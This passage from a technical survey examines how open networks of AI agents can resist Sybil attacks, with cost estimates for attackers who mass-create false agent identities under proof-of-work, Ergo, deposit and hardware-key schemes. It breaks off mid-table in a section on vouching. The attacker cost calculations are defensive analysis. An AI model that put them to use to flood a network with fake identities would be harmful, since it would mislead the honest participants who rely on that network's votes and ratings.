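The attackers therefore have at least q accepted identities, which can vouch for any number of others. With q = 10, suppose three attackers have 4.9, 4.9 and 3.2 times the resources of the weakest agent, or 13 times in total. They can pass the test as 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 agents, one more than they need. The proof assumes that members can vouch without limit, so a network that limits how many identities each member can vouch for may resist the attack better.

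Even one attacker with minimal resources can gain extra identities if honest members test newcomers at different times. The attacker divides the honest members into groups of at least q, the number of vouchers the insurer requires. It presents one identity to the first group, passes their tests, and then presents a different identity to the next group. Each identity gets at least q honest vouchers, so the insurer accepts them all. With h honest members, the attacker can get ⌊h/q⌋ identities, which is 1,000 when h = 10,000 and q = 10. Raising q to 100 cuts the number of identities to 100, but every honest newcomer then needs 100 vouchers too.

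A network that can function with up to a third of its identities dishonest can tolerate only about one dishonest party in 300 if each attacker can hold 100 identities.

To prevent this, all members have to test newcomers at the same time. An honest agent can pass simultaneous tests if they are computational puzzles, because Douceur gives a way to combine puzzles from many testers and solve them together. If an attacker combines the puzzles given to two of its identities, a tester can notice that their solutions match. Storage tests probably can't be combined, since data stored for one tester leaves less space for the next.

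### What Douceur's results rule out

Douceur concludes that a network with no logically central authority can rule out Sybil attacks only under assumptions he calls "extreme and unrealistic": the parties must have matching resources and must coordinate their tests. He lists three conditions:

- All parties have nearly the same resources.
- All parties test all identities at the same time, across the whole network.
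- If the network accepts identities on the word of others, the number of vouchers it requires is greater than the number of dishonest parties in the whole network.

The attacks are proved within the model. Douceur's view that no large network could meet the conditions is a judgement, though an open network of agents clearly fails the first condition, since it may include both a hobbyist's laptop and a company's data centre. The results also don't show that an attack is cheap or worth carrying out. A network that can tolerate some false agents may still be able to make it too expensive to create large numbers of them.

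The authority doesn't have to be an official registry. Douceur points to a storage network that identified machines by their internet addresses, which made it rely on the organisations that hand those addresses out. Such a system can fail when someone else changes the rules, and he warned that a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would weaken this network. An ordinary certificate authority isn't enough, because it checks that an applicant controls a name but doesn't stop the applicant from getting certificates for a thousand other names.

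### Why not require one agent per person?

Some networks for people try to give each person exactly one account. World ID, for example, photographs people's irises to check that they have not registered before. This works because people can't copy their eyes, and because the network is meant to have only one account per person.

Neither reason applies to agents. A program has no body to scan, and an insurer may have good reason to run 1,000 copies of its agent on a busy day. Attestation can't show how many operators there are either. In Grigor and colleagues' system, two operators with the same configuration share an identifier, and one operator can get a new identifier by making a trivial change.

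A network could count owners instead of agents. BAID supports this because each verified user has a public list of registered agents. Moltbook's owners, who have 88 agents each on average, would then get one vote each. But someone still has to check that no owner registers twice, so the network would again need a trusted authority. A public list also lets anyone link all of one person's agents, which is the privacy problem that Flanagan raises. And owners can sell or lend their verified identities, although an attacker would then have to pay for each extra vote.

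The right thing to count depends on what the network is deciding:

| Decision | What the network could count | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on rules | Verified owners | Owners can sell their votes |
| Rationing a free service | Requests per owner | An attacker can use other people's identities |
| Rating a clinic | Completed and paid transactions | The clinic can pay for transactions with itself |
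| Sharing rewards for computing work | Work that others have checked | Large operators earn the most |
| Getting independent opinions | Owners, and the models behind their agents | Owners can collude in secret |

Counting the agents' owners does not show how many independent opinions there are, even if every owner is honest. If five hospitals' agents all run on the same rented model, they may make the same mistake, so the insurer has something closer to one opinion than five.

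## How much does a proof-of-work puzzle at joining cost an attacker?

An open network can't stop one operator from generating thousands of keys, but it can require proof of work for each key it admits. A newcomer has to solve a puzzle that takes many attempts to solve but only one to check, so the network needs neither a payment system nor a registry. If the puzzle takes five seconds, an attacker can bring in 10,000 false agents for only about 70 cents. A longer puzzle costs the attacker more, but honest agents have to solve it too.

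### From junk mail to joining a network

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed computational puzzles as a defence against junk email. A sender would have to compute a "pricing function" of the message, the time and the recipient's address. The recipient's software would discard the message if the answer was wrong or the time was too far from the present. The few seconds of computing needed for each message would matter little to someone sending a single email, but would add up for someone sending millions.

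A pricing function has to be moderately hard to compute and easy to check. Dwork and Naor add that solving many puzzles together must not reduce the work needed for each one, which rules out some puzzles that look suitable. For example, finding the numbers in a list that add up to a given total is slow the first time, but after some preparatory work on the list, a solver can do it quickly for many totals. One function they recommend is the square root modulo a 1,024-bit prime, which takes about 1,000 multiplications to find and one to check.

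Back invented a simpler version in 1997 without knowing of their work. In *Hashcash* (Back, 2002), the sender searches for a string whose hash starts with a set number of zero bits. The string contains the name of the service, so a solution for one server doesn't work at another, and each server keeps a list of the solutions it has already accepted. A network can use the same puzzle for admission by putting the newcomer's public key in the string.

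### The puzzle step by step

1. The newcomer generates a key pair and sends its public key, K, to a member of the network.
2. The member replies with a fresh random challenge, c, and a deadline.
3. The newcomer tries n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the hash of K, c and n together starts with d zero bits.
4. It sends n, signed with its private key.
5. The member computes the hash once and counts the zeros. It also checks the signature and the deadline, and that nobody has already used c.

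The output of a good hash function is unpredictable, so the newcomer can do no better than trial and error. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 2^d, so a solution takes 2^d attempts on average. With d = 26, that is about 67 million attempts, which take about five seconds on a processor core that makes 13.4 million attempts a second.

If the string left out K, the solution would not be tied to one key. An attacker could pass the member's challenge to another newcomer and use that newcomer's solution to join. With K in the string, only the agent that holds the matching private key can use the solution to join.

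The challenge prevents attackers from stockpiling solutions. Back describes an attacker who spends a year computing solutions that all become valid on the same day. Without the challenge, one core taking five seconds per solution could prepare 6.3 million identities in that time.

A network with no central gatekeeper still needs someone to issue the challenge. If each of 1,000 members issues its own, an honest newcomer needs 83 minutes to solve them all. Back suggests using a public value that nobody can predict, such as the week's winning lottery numbers, so that one solution satisfies everyone. But an attacker then has a week between draws, in which a single core can prepare about 121,000 identities. Changing the value every ten minutes reduces this to 120.

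Solving time also depends on luck. About 37% of newcomers will take longer than the average, and 5% will take more than three times as long. The network can reduce this variation by replacing the puzzle with 16 smaller ones, each requiring four fewer zero bits. The average time stays the same, and the standard deviation falls to a quarter. Back credits this idea to Juels and Brainard. Splitting the puzzle helps honest newcomers, who solve it once, more than attackers, whose luck averages out over thousands of puzzles.

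Each extra zero bit doubles the work, so a network that sets difficulty by counting zeros can choose a puzzle that takes five seconds or ten, but not seven. Tor Project's *Onion service proof-of-work* describes a finer scale, which the Tor anonymity network uses to protect sites from floods of requests. The solver's effort is the largest possible hash value divided by the hash value the solver found. With 20-bit values, a hash of 6,317 counts as an effort of 165.

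### The price of 10,000 identities

If each identity takes five seconds of computation, 10,000 identities take 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours on one core. The table's costs use round figures for computing speed and rental prices, which an operator should replace with current ones.

| Hardware | Attempts a second | Rent per hour | Time for 10,000 identities | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cloud processor core | 13.4 million | 5 cents | 14 hours | 70 cents |
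| One graphics card | 10 billion | 50 cents | 67 seconds | 1 cent |
| One Bitcoin mining machine | 100 trillion | $1 | Less than a hundredth of a second | Almost nothing |

The last row applies only if the network's puzzle has the same form as Bitcoin's, because Bitcoin mining chips can't solve any other kind. PyBitmessage's *Proof of work* explains that the messaging system Bitmessage uses a different hash function, SHA-512, partly so that people can't easily use Bitcoin hardware to solve its puzzles. Attackers can still use graphics cards, which can run any hash function.

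Graphics cards and special chips compute ordinary hashes so fast because each hash needs hardly any memory, so a manufacturer can fit many copies of the circuit on one chip. A memory-hard function makes each attempt read from a large block of memory. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, build on a suggestion by Abadi and colleagues that memory speeds differ much less between machines than processor speeds do. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, report that such puzzles reduced the gap between the slowest and fastest machines to a factor of four. An ordinary puzzle that took a desktop computer of the time ten seconds could take a Palm Pilot, a handheld organiser, an hour or more.

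If a graphics card were only four times as fast as a core but cost ten times as much, an attacker would have no reason to rent one, and 10,000 identities would cost 70 cents again. But the factor of four comes from machines of the early 2000s, and today's graphics cards read memory much faster than ordinary processors do. Even a perfect memory-hard function only removes the attacker's discount, so it can't raise the cost above the original 70 cents.

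### What an identity is worth

At five seconds per puzzle, the 4,000 false agents that could mislead the insurer about a clinic in the earlier example cost 28 cents to create. If their answers get a single $1,000 claim paid, that is 25 cents per agent, about 3,600 times what each one cost.

The network can make the puzzle longer until solving it costs as much as an identity can earn. The next table shows how long an honest agent with one core would then take to solve it.

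| What one identity earns | If attackers rent ordinary cores | If attackers rent graphics cards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 12 minutes | 15 hours |
| 25 cents | 5 hours | 16 days |
| $1 | 20 hours | 62 days |

A puzzle can therefore protect things worth very little per identity, such as a free trial or a place on a mailing list. If each identity earns an attacker a dollar, a puzzle slow enough to deter the attacker would drive away honest agents first. Each identity may also be worth more to an attacker that has many, because a majority can decide a vote.

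### The calculation for email

Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard a puzzle would have to be to stop spam if every email required one, and whether ordinary senders could tolerate it.

Laurie and Clayton first treated the spammer as a business. In 2004 a computer cost at most $1 a day to run, including its purchase price, electricity and internet connection. Spammers charged about 0.005 cents a message, so each machine had to send 20,000 a day to break even, and a puzzle taking 4.3 seconds per message would have prevented that. But if puzzles made spam scarce, the price could return to the 0.1 cents that spammers had once charged. At the response rates of the time, an advertiser who made $33 on each sale could afford that, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. Allowing the spammer some profit, Laurie and Clayton concluded that the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds per message, limiting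 each machine to 2,000 a day.

They then assumed that spammers would steal computing time instead of buying it. If spammers controlled a million hijacked machines, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, which would require a puzzle that takes nearly six minutes to solve.

Both limits were above the average of about 60 legitimate messages a day per machine, not counting mailing lists. But allowing for the fast machines spammers would buy used up most of the margin in the first calculation, and some honest senders send far more than the average. Laurie and Clayton checked a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The looser limit would have stopped 0.62% of them from sending some of their mail, and the stricter one 1.56%. Hourly limits mattered more because many people switched their computers on only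 to send mail. The looser hourly limit would have hindered 5% of customers, and the stricter one 13%.

According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made the scheme unusable for email. In a 2018 mailing-list thread, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Clayton explained that the 2004 paper's point was that solving a puzzle does not distinguish good senders from bad ones, not that there was a way round the puzzle.

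Back objected that the calculation ignored schemes that require proof of work only for the first message between strangers. Laurie (2004, *3. Proof-of-work analysis*) replied that such schemes might change the figures but would add many complications, and that proof of work could not be a complete solution by itself.

A puzzle at joining is closer to Back's version. An honest agent solves it once and may stay for years, so it could accept an hour's work, even though an email sender could not accept 43 seconds. This answers the objection about busy honest senders, but the objection about theft remains, because an attacker with a million hijacked machines could solve 24 million hour-long puzzles a day without paying for any of the computing.

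### One-time and repeated puzzles

With a one-time puzzle, an attacker can keep adding identities and keep them all. One core that solves a puzzle every five seconds adds 17,280 identities a day. A network can prevent this build-up by making every member solve a new puzzle at regular intervals and removing those that don't. Each identity then uses some of the attacker's computing power for as long as it remains a member.

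| Each identity solves a five-second puzzle | Identities one core can maintain | Cost to 10,000 honest members |
|---|---|---|
| Once | No limit | 70 cents in total |
| Every day | 17,280 | $250 a year |
| Every hour | 720 | $6,100 a year |
| Every minute | 12 | $365,000 a year |

As with Douceur's resource tests, all members have to work on their puzzles at the same time, which a short deadline enforces. If solutions are due within ten seconds, an attacker needs 5,000 cores working at once, or seven graphics cards, to admit 10,000 false agents. But about 14% of honest members with one core would miss that deadline through bad luck, unless the network splits each puzzle into smaller ones.

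Repeating the puzzle does little against a brief attack. If agents must solve a puzzle every hour, an attacker that needs its 10,000 agents for a single vote pays 70 cents for that hour, while the honest members pay $6,100 to stay all year.

Aspnes (2026), in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, sets out a general argument of this kind, which seems to have begun as folklore among researchers:

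1. Honest members have to spend at least some fixed fraction of what the attacker spends, or the attacker's identities will outnumber theirs.
2. They have to spend more than the thing they are protecting is worth, or the attacker can make a profit by outspending them.
3. They have to do this every time they make a decision, whereas the attacker can wait and pay for only one.

Suppose a network decides by simple majority vote each month who receives a $1,000 payment. To make an attack unprofitable, honest members must spend about $1,000 on computing for each vote, or $12,000 a year to protect $12,000 in payments, while an attacker that strikes once pays for only one month. Aspnes notes that more rigorous analyses have been similarly pessimistic, although there are some reasons to be less so. Gupta, Saia and Young likewise observe in *Peace Through Superior Puzzling* that existing defences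 require honest participants to spend at a rate proportional to the attacker's.

Bitcoin has relied on proof of work for years. It avoids part of the problem by paying participants in its own currency, so honest members get back much of what they spend. Aspnes does not think Bitcoin disproves the argument, and cites work by Leshno and colleagues in which an attacker that can rent enough hardware takes over the record of payments at almost no net cost. Aspnes suspects that Bitcoin survives partly because it is large. Hardly anyone could gather enough machines in secret, and the few organisations that do most of the computing could agree to undo a successful attack. A new network of agents has neither protection, and an attacker could overwhelm it with hardware that is already for rent.

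### Proof of work in ANP2

ANP2 is an open network in which agents publish signed messages, take on tasks for one another and vote on which agents to trust. Its draft specification lists proof of work as one of three defences against false agents, along with an agent's standing in the network and limits on how fast it can act.

ANP2's own descriptions differ on whether trust votes require a proof-of-work puzzle. *After ClawHavoc* (ANP2 Network, 2026) states that every vote does. The documentation on Socket's page for *anp2-mcp-server*, a program that connects agents to ANP2, says that publishing a profile and requesting a task require proof of work, but mentions no such requirement for trust votes. An operator that relies on these votes should test whether the network rejects one without a solution.

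In the design that ANP2 Network describes, the work behind the votes for an agent determines a factor that dampens its trust score:

factor = tanh(W / NORM)

W is the sum of 2^d over every vote the agent has received, where d is the number of zero bits in that vote's solution, and NORM is a constant. As W grows, tanh(W/NORM) rises from 0 towards 1 and levels off, reaching 0.76 when W equals NORM and 0.96 when W is twice NORM.

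The factor measures the total computation behind an agent's votes, not the number of voters, so it favours whoever spends the most computing time. A thousand votes with 16-bit puzzles count for about as much as one vote with a 26-bit puzzle. The post gives no value for NORM, but if it equals the work in 1,000 five-second puzzles, an attacker can raise its agent's factor to 0.96 with 2,000 such puzzles, which cost 14 cents on rented cores. An honest agent with ten votes from satisfied clients, each with one such puzzle, would have a factor of only 0.01. The score also depends on how trusted each voter is, so a high factor alone doesn't make an agent trusted.

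ANP2 also offers each new agent a first task worth 10 credits, minus a one-credit fee. If the profile puzzle took five seconds and the speed limits did not slow the attacker, 10,000 false agents would earn 90,000 credits for 70 cents. *Verifiable identity is half the story* (ANP2 Network, 2026) explains that nobody can sell credits for money, which limits the gain. An attacker could still spend them on work by honest agents.

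Other parts of joining may be harder than the puzzle. In a test that ANP2 Network reported in June 2026, one of its developers joined as a stranger would, using only the public instructions. The new agent solved its puzzle and appeared in the network, but it never received a first task because the instructions gave an example in a format that the program handing out tasks silently ignored. Getting past an obstacle like this takes an honest newcomer as much work as an attacker with 10,000 agents, because the attacker has to find the right format only once.

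In *Reputation You Can Mint for Free Is Not Reputation*, ANP2 Network describes proof of work as "a floor under the cost of existing" and treats it as only one part of a defence. It argues that a network must also penalise vouching for a bad agent, and should base reputation on completed tasks that an independent party has checked. This is a reasonable reply to Aspnes's argument, which assumes that the cost of the puzzle alone has to exceed the value of an attack. If vouching and work records provide most of the protection, the puzzle only has to stop people from creating millions of identities for free. With a five-second puzzle, registering 1.5 million agents, as many as Moltbook had, would cost about $100.

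Some attacks need very few identities. ANP2 Network gives the example of ClawHavoc, a campaign in early 2026 that placed about 1,184 malicious add-ons in a marketplace for AI agents and affected an estimated 300,000 users. According to the post, the campaign used 12 publisher accounts. Solving a five-second puzzle for each account would have taken the attacker one minute of computing, and solving one for every add-on would have cost about 8 cents in total.

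## Can joining be made dearer for an attacker than for honest agents?

A puzzle of fixed difficulty takes the same work for an agent that arrives alone as for each of 10,000 that arrive together. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) proposes a scheme called Ergo, in which joining takes more work as the number of recent arrivals rises. An attacker that brings in many identities at once therefore makes joining harder for itself, and must do the work for each identity. An honest agent does the work once, and faces the increase only if it arrives during the attack.

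### How Ergo works

A server handles admissions. Costs are in units, and one unit is the work needed for the easiest puzzle.

1. At the start, the server admits every agent that solves a one-unit puzzle.
2. Each later newcomer gets a puzzle of one unit, plus one more for every agent that has joined recently. "Recently" means the average time between honest arrivals. If honest agents usually arrive once a second, the server counts the joins in the past second.
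3. When joins and departures together exceed one-eleventh of the membership, the server holds a purge. Every member has to solve a one-unit puzzle at the same time, and the server removes those that fail.
4. Both counts then start again from zero.

The purge is a resource test of the kind Douceur described, so an attacker can keep only as many false agents as it has computing power for. Suppose it has one-eighteenth of all the computing power. If the network has 1,100 members after a purge, at most about 61 of them are false. The next purge comes once 100 agents have joined or left. If all 100 are false newcomers, the network has 161 false agents out of 1,200, or 13%.

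The server can't distinguish honest newcomers from false ones, so it has to estimate the honest join rate from turnover. It saves a list of members and waits until the differences between that list and the current one reach five-eighths of the current membership. It then divides the current membership by the elapsed time. If a network of 10,000 takes 5,000 seconds to change that much, the estimate is two honest joins a second.

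An attacker has limited influence on this figure. False agents that join and then fail a purge appear on neither list. As long as false agents make up less than one-sixth of each list, honest agents must account for a substantial part of the difference between the lists. The purges enforce the one-sixth limit regardless of the estimate, so a bad estimate changes how much agents spend but not how many false agents remain.

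### Why honest spending grows with the square root

Suppose honest agents join at a rate of J a second, and all agents, honest and false, at a rate of A. In a large attack nearly all the joins are false. If joining costs p units, then each second:

- the attacker spends about pA
- honest newcomers spend pJ
- honest members spend an amount proportional to A on purges, because more joins mean more purges.

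The server's count makes p about A/J. Honest newcomers therefore spend (A/J) × J = A. If purges also cost A, honest agents spend 2A in total. The attacker spends T = A²/J, so A = √(TJ), and honest spending is

2√(TJ).

When an attacker spends 100 times as much, honest agents have to spend only ten times as much. If one honest agent and about 100 false ones join each second, the attacker spends about 10,000 units a second and honest agents spend about 200.

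This derivation leaves out a constant that matters in practice. A purge requires one unit from every member and happens each time one-eleventh of the membership changes, so each join or departure leads to about 11 units of purging. The next table includes purging and gives all figures in units per second. It assumes one honest join and one honest departure a second, and a network large enough that the number of units required to join rises between purges.

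| False joins | Attacker spends | Honest newcomers spend | Honest members spend on purges | Honest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 22 | 24 |
| 10 | 120 | 12 | 132 | 144 |
| 100 | 10,200 | 102 | 1,122 | 1,224 |
| 1,000 | 1,002,000 | 1,002 | 11,022 | 12,024 |

Honest agents spend slightly more than the attacker in the smallest attack, about an eighth as much in the next, and about 1/83 as much in the largest.

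### What the theorem assumes

The theorem holds if the attacker has at most one-eighteenth of the computing power. With very high probability, false agents then stay below one-sixth of the membership, and honest spending grows no faster than

α⁶β⁴(√(T(J+1)) + J).

Here α is the most that the honest join rate can change from one period to the next, and β limits how unevenly honest agents arrive and leave within a period. If both are 2, the factor in front is 1,024. The lemma behind the theorem has powers as high as α¹¹β¹⁴. Even when honest agents arrive at a perfectly steady rate, the proof guarantees only that the estimated join rate is between 1/418 and 267 times the true one. The theorem therefore shows how costs grow, but an operator can't use it to set a budget.

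The limit of one-eighteenth means honest agents must have at least 17 times the attacker's computing power. Ergo lets them leave most of it idle, which the folklore argument set out by Aspnes does not account for, but they still need it available for every purge.

### Simulations

Gupta and colleagues simulated Ergo with a week of recorded joins and departures from Bitcoin, and with artificial data modelled on BitTorrent, Ethereum and Gnutella. The networks began with about 10,000 members. The attacker did between one and about a million units of puzzle work a second, for 10,000 seconds at each rate. The simulation added up the work the puzzles would require without solving any.

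Once the attacker did 100 or more units of work a second, Ergo required no more work from honest agents than any of three earlier defences. In the largest attacks it required up to 100 times less. One of the earlier defences, REMP, has members solve puzzles at a fixed rate chosen for the worst attack they might face, so they do the same amount of work even when nobody is attacking. When Ergo was combined with a classifier that spots false newcomers, it required up to 1,000 times less work than the earlier defences. The simulation took the classifier's 98% accuracy from another study, and a classifier with that error rate would also turn away some honest agents.

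When the attacker spent 10,000 units a second, the estimated join rate was between 0.08 and 4 times the true rate. This is far more accurate than the proof guarantees, but when the estimate is 0.08 times the true rate, the server counts joins over a period 12.5 times too long, so honest newcomers must spend proportionally more to join.

The largest simulated attacks are also hard to reconcile with the theorem's limit on the attacker. In a network of 10,000, an attacker within that limit can solve fewer than 600 easy puzzles in the time members get to solve one. It could spend a million units a second only if that time were about half a millisecond, which is too short for a message to cross the internet.

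### Could another pricing rule do better?

*Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2019) proves that schemes of this type can't improve on the square root by more than a constant factor. The proof covers any network that bases its entry price on the honest and false join rates and tests all members after a set amount of turnover. In the proof, the attacker adds false agents steadily and lets them fail each purge. A price below the ratio of false joins to honest ones lets the attacker afford enough joins to make purges expensive, while a price above it makes honest newcomers pay too much. The proof doesn't cover networks that have other evidence about who is joining.

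The same paper's scheme, GMCom, had already reached the square root, but according to *ToGCom* (2020), it did so only when the network always knew the honest join rate and honest joins were a fixed time apart.

Saia and Young later worked with Chakraborty, Islam and others on a similar problem, in which an attacker floods a server with requests. In *Bankrupting DoS Attackers* (2022), the server raises its price by one unit with each request and resets it when an estimator indicates that an honest request has arrived. This steady increase gave better results than prices that rose faster or slower. The paper's lower bound also covers servers that set prices partly at random, so randomness would not help much.

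They also studied message delays, which affect agents too, because the work required can increase while a newcomer is still solving its puzzle. In their version for slow networks, the work required goes up in powers of two, and a client that has done too little must solve another puzzle. A client that the server refuses three times does 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of work for a service that requires 8.

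Ergo treats each join as instantaneous, so an implementer must decide when to set the puzzle's difficulty. If the server sets it when a newcomer requests a puzzle but counts only completed joins, an attacker can collect thousands of easy puzzles before the difficulty rises. If the server counts requests instead, the attacker can raise the difficulty without solving anything. Requiring solutions to meet the difficulty in force when they arrive avoids both problems, but honest newcomers may then have to solve several puzzles.

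### Ergo in a network of agents

Suppose one unit takes five seconds on one processor core, as in the earlier examples. An honest newcomer with one core waits eight and a half minutes when there are 100 false joins a second, and nearly an hour and a half when there are 1,000. An agent that starts up for a single task may give up.

An attacker may only want to cause the delay. To keep up 100 false joins a second, the attacker needs the equivalent of 51,000 cores, or 69 graphics cards, which together cost about $34 an hour. Smaller networks are cheaper to block. If one honest agent arrives each minute, the server counts joins over a whole minute, so 100 false joins a minute have the same effect. The attacker then needs little more than one graphics card, at a cost of about 57 cents an hour.

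An attacker that wants to add members rather than cause delays can join slowly. If one false agent joins for each honest one, each false join takes only three units of work. If honest agents arrive once a second, 10,000 false agents can join in under three hours using about $2 of rented cores. Only the purges can then remove them.

Rented hardware also undermines the purges. In a network of 10,000 single-core agents, one graphics card has more than one-eighteenth of the total computing power, so the theorem no longer applies. Fourteen cards, rented for $7 an hour, can solve as many easy puzzles in five seconds as all the honest agents together. A perfect memory-hard puzzle would force the attacker to rent 10,000 cores instead, for $500 an hour. Ergo is therefore better suited to networks whose honest members have large machines than to networks of small devices.

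Purges can also remove honest agents that are slow or briefly offline. These agents then have to rejoin as newcomers and meet the entry requirement, however high the attack has raised it.

Gupta and colleagues show how a randomly chosen committee of members could replace the server, which someone would otherwise have to run. The committee must be able to reach every honest agent within a known time, and its members must agree on the order of all joins and departures. The proof requires a committee larger than 3,300 times the natural logarithm of the membership. For a network of 10,000 members, that is over 30,000 committee members. A smaller committee may well work, but the proof doesn't cover it.

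### Resources that identities can share

If a network requires agents to solve a puzzle to join, each additional identity takes more computing time because it needs its own solution. A network can instead require something that an agent keeps, such as a phone number, a deposit or a device. The cost per identity then depends on how many identities can share it.

Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, calculate how much sharing saves an attacker. Suppose a resource costs K and supports m identities, and each identity has a further cost c of its own. A network that assumes one resource per identity overestimates the attacker's cost by a factor of up to

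(K + c) / (K/m + c).

They apply this to phone verification, using prices from 2013 and 2014. A SIM card cost as little as 14 cents and could verify at least five accounts. Each account also needed an email address and a solved CAPTCHA, which together cost 0.57 cents. The apparent cost was 14.57 cents an account, but sharing a SIM card among five accounts cut it to 3.37 cents, a factor of 4.3. With SIM cards at 42 cents, the factor was 1.6.

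Raising the price of joining can increase an attacker's advantage over honest users. In the 42-cent case, an honest user's cheapest option was a single verification code, while the attacker bought SIM cards. If the price of a code rose by a cent, only the honest user would pay more. Limiting each phone number to three accounts would remove the attacker's advantage without raising the price for a user with one account.

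The Tor network loosened a limit on joining in 2023, when it raised the number of relays allowed per internet address from two to eight. Maleki and colleagues estimate that this cut the cost of one attack by 8% to 72%, depending on how much an address costs compared with a relay.

### Refundable deposits

A deposit costs an honest agent little if it gets the money back. *AetherWeave* (Alpturer, Doumanidis and Zohar, 2026) uses deposits to protect peer discovery, which is how machines in a network learn one another's addresses. Each identity needs its own fixed deposit, held by a program on a blockchain. A machine proves that it has a deposit without revealing which one, so others can't link its network address to its money.

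The network destroys the deposit of any machine that asks too many others for addresses. In each round, a machine has to commit to a list of the machines it will contact, which becomes a number c. With each request it sends the value

ac + k,

where k is the secret that controls its deposit and a is a secret number for that round. One such value reveals nothing useful. A machine that wants to exceed its quota needs a second list, and two values are enough to work out k. If lists numbered 2 and 4 give values of 11 and 17, then a is (17 − 11)/(4 − 2) = 3, and k is 11 − 3 × 2 = 5. Anyone who has k can have the deposit destroyed.

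In simulations with 10,000 machines and a quota of 400 requests a round, the network almost always caught violators within one round. The prototype ran up to 100 full machines.

If each identity requires a $100 deposit, an attacker needs $1 million for 10,000 identities, but gets the money back unless it breaks the rule. Alpturer and colleagues suggest that deposits might change only once a week, with a further delay before withdrawal. At 5% interest, locking up $1 million for a week costs about $960, or roughly 10 cents an identity.

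The fees may cost more. Joining and leaving together take about 1.57 million units of gas, which Ethereum charges for computation. If each unit costs a billionth of an ether and an ether is worth $3,000, the fees come to about $4.70 per identity, or $47,000 for 10,000 identities. Honest agents pay the same fee per identity, and it is non-refundable for everyone.

The threat of losing a deposit deters only misconduct that others can prove. Sending too many requests leaves mathematical evidence, but giving the insurer a false opinion of a clinic does not. An attacker could therefore give a false opinion, collect its reward and then withdraw its deposits.

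Deposits also exclude agents without capital, as Alpturer and colleagues acknowledge. Their network still lets such agents join, but without its guarantees. A wealthy attacker can afford the deposits, and each extra identity costs it no more than the first.

### Keys built into hardware

Many computers contain a security chip with a key that the manufacturer has certified. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, proposes to give each such device at most one agent identity. The proposal is an individual's IETF draft, which expired in November 2026. Drake is affiliated with 1id.com, which appears in the draft as an issuer of identities, and so has an interest in the design. Enrolment with a security chip works as follows:

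1. The agent sends a registrar the chip's certificate.
2. The registrar checks the manufacturer's signature and asks a central registry whether the chip already has an identity.
3. The registrar encrypts a secret so that only that chip can decrypt it.
4. The agent returns the decrypted secret and receives its identity.

The registry never deletes the link between chip and identity, so an operator can't escape a bad record by re-enrolling the same chip. One identity can use several devices, which allows for repairs and backups. Agents without a suitable chip can join at a lower tier.

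| Tier | Where the key is | What another identity takes |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A security chip in a computer | Another chip |
| Portable | A USB security key or smart card | Another key or card |
| Enclave | A protected area of a processor | Another device, though the quality of proof varies by maker |
| Virtual | A security chip simulated for a virtual machine | Nothing, for whoever controls the simulation |
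| Declared | Ordinary software | Nothing, apart from any limits on enrolment |

If a USB security key costs $30, then 10,000 portable identities cost $300,000. But an attacker with 10,000 hijacked computers already has the chips. Honest agents that run on rented cloud machines often have no access to a physical chip, so they would start in the same low tiers as the false agents. The chip in a used computer may also already belong to another identity when someone buys it.

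The rule of one identity per device applies only within a namespace, the set of identities under one issuer or registry. The same $30 key can enrol in 100 namespaces, so each identity costs 30 cents if a receiving agent accepts all 100. The agent can detect the reuse by comparing the devices' fingerprints, but it has to decide which issuers check hardware honestly. This is because the shared namespace that Drake plans has no governing body and is not yet operating, and anyone with a domain name can start a separate one.

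### The cost of 10,000 false agents

The following comparison uses the same example prices throughout. The figure for Ergo assumes one honest join and 100 false joins a second.

| Requirement | Cost of 10,000 identities | Who has difficulty joining or staying |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed five-second puzzle | 70 cents | Hardly anyone |
| Ergo, with rented cores | $71, plus up to 70 cents for each purge | Newcomers during an attack, and slow devices |
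| Ergo, with graphics cards | About $1, plus about 1 cent for each purge | The same agents |
| $100 deposit for a week | $48,000 in fees and interest, with $1 million locked up | Agents without capital |
| $30 security key, one identity each | $300,000 | Agents on cloud machines |

The earlier attack on the insurer earned 25 cents per false agent, so a deposit with a $4.70 fee would make it unprofitable even if the attacker got every deposit back. But an honest agent that expected to earn less than $4.70 from the network would stay away too.

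## How does vouching admit newcomers, and how many false agents can slip through?

Under vouching, a newcomer needs an introduction instead of computing power or money. An existing member signs a statement that the network should admit the newcomer, and other members rely on it. An honest agent can easily get an introduction from a partner in the network, while an attacker has to fool a member. However, one fooled member may let in many false agents.

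The idea of vouching comes from PGP, an email encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. PGP needs no certificate authority. Users sign each other's public keys after checking who owns them, and a stranger can accept a key because someone they trust has signed it. These signatures form a web of trust. Debian, a free operating system that volunteers maintain, uses one when it admits new developers.

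### PANDA

Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *PANDA*, apply the web of trust to language-model agents. In their system, agents with different operators find one another and form teams without a central registry. Admission works as follows:

1. The newcomer proves its identity to one or more members outside the network, for example at a meeting where people check each other's keys.
2. Each of those members signs a certificate containing the newcomer's public key, name, skills and the time of signing.
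3. Members pass certificates on to one another, so each agent builds up a partial map of who has signed for whom.
4. Each agent chooses an anchor, which is either itself or one of the network's founding agents, and a depth, n.
5. The agent trusts every other agent it can reach from its anchor in at most n signatures.

Suppose the insurer's agent anchors on itself and has signed for the hospital. The hospital has signed for a laboratory, and the laboratory for a courier. With n = 2, the insurer's agent trusts the hospital and the laboratory but not the courier. With n = 3, it also trusts the courier.

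In the main experiment, 1,000 agents joined a network with five founders over 60 seconds. Each had signatures from two randomly chosen members. For the next 30 seconds, about one agent joined and one left every second. At depth three, agents that anchored on a founder trusted nearly 70% of the agents then running, while those that anchored on themselves trusted only about 100.

Laws and Nita-Rotaru also varied the numbers of vouches and agents. The table shows results at depth three for agents that anchored on a founder.

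| Agents | Vouches needed | Founders | Agents trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
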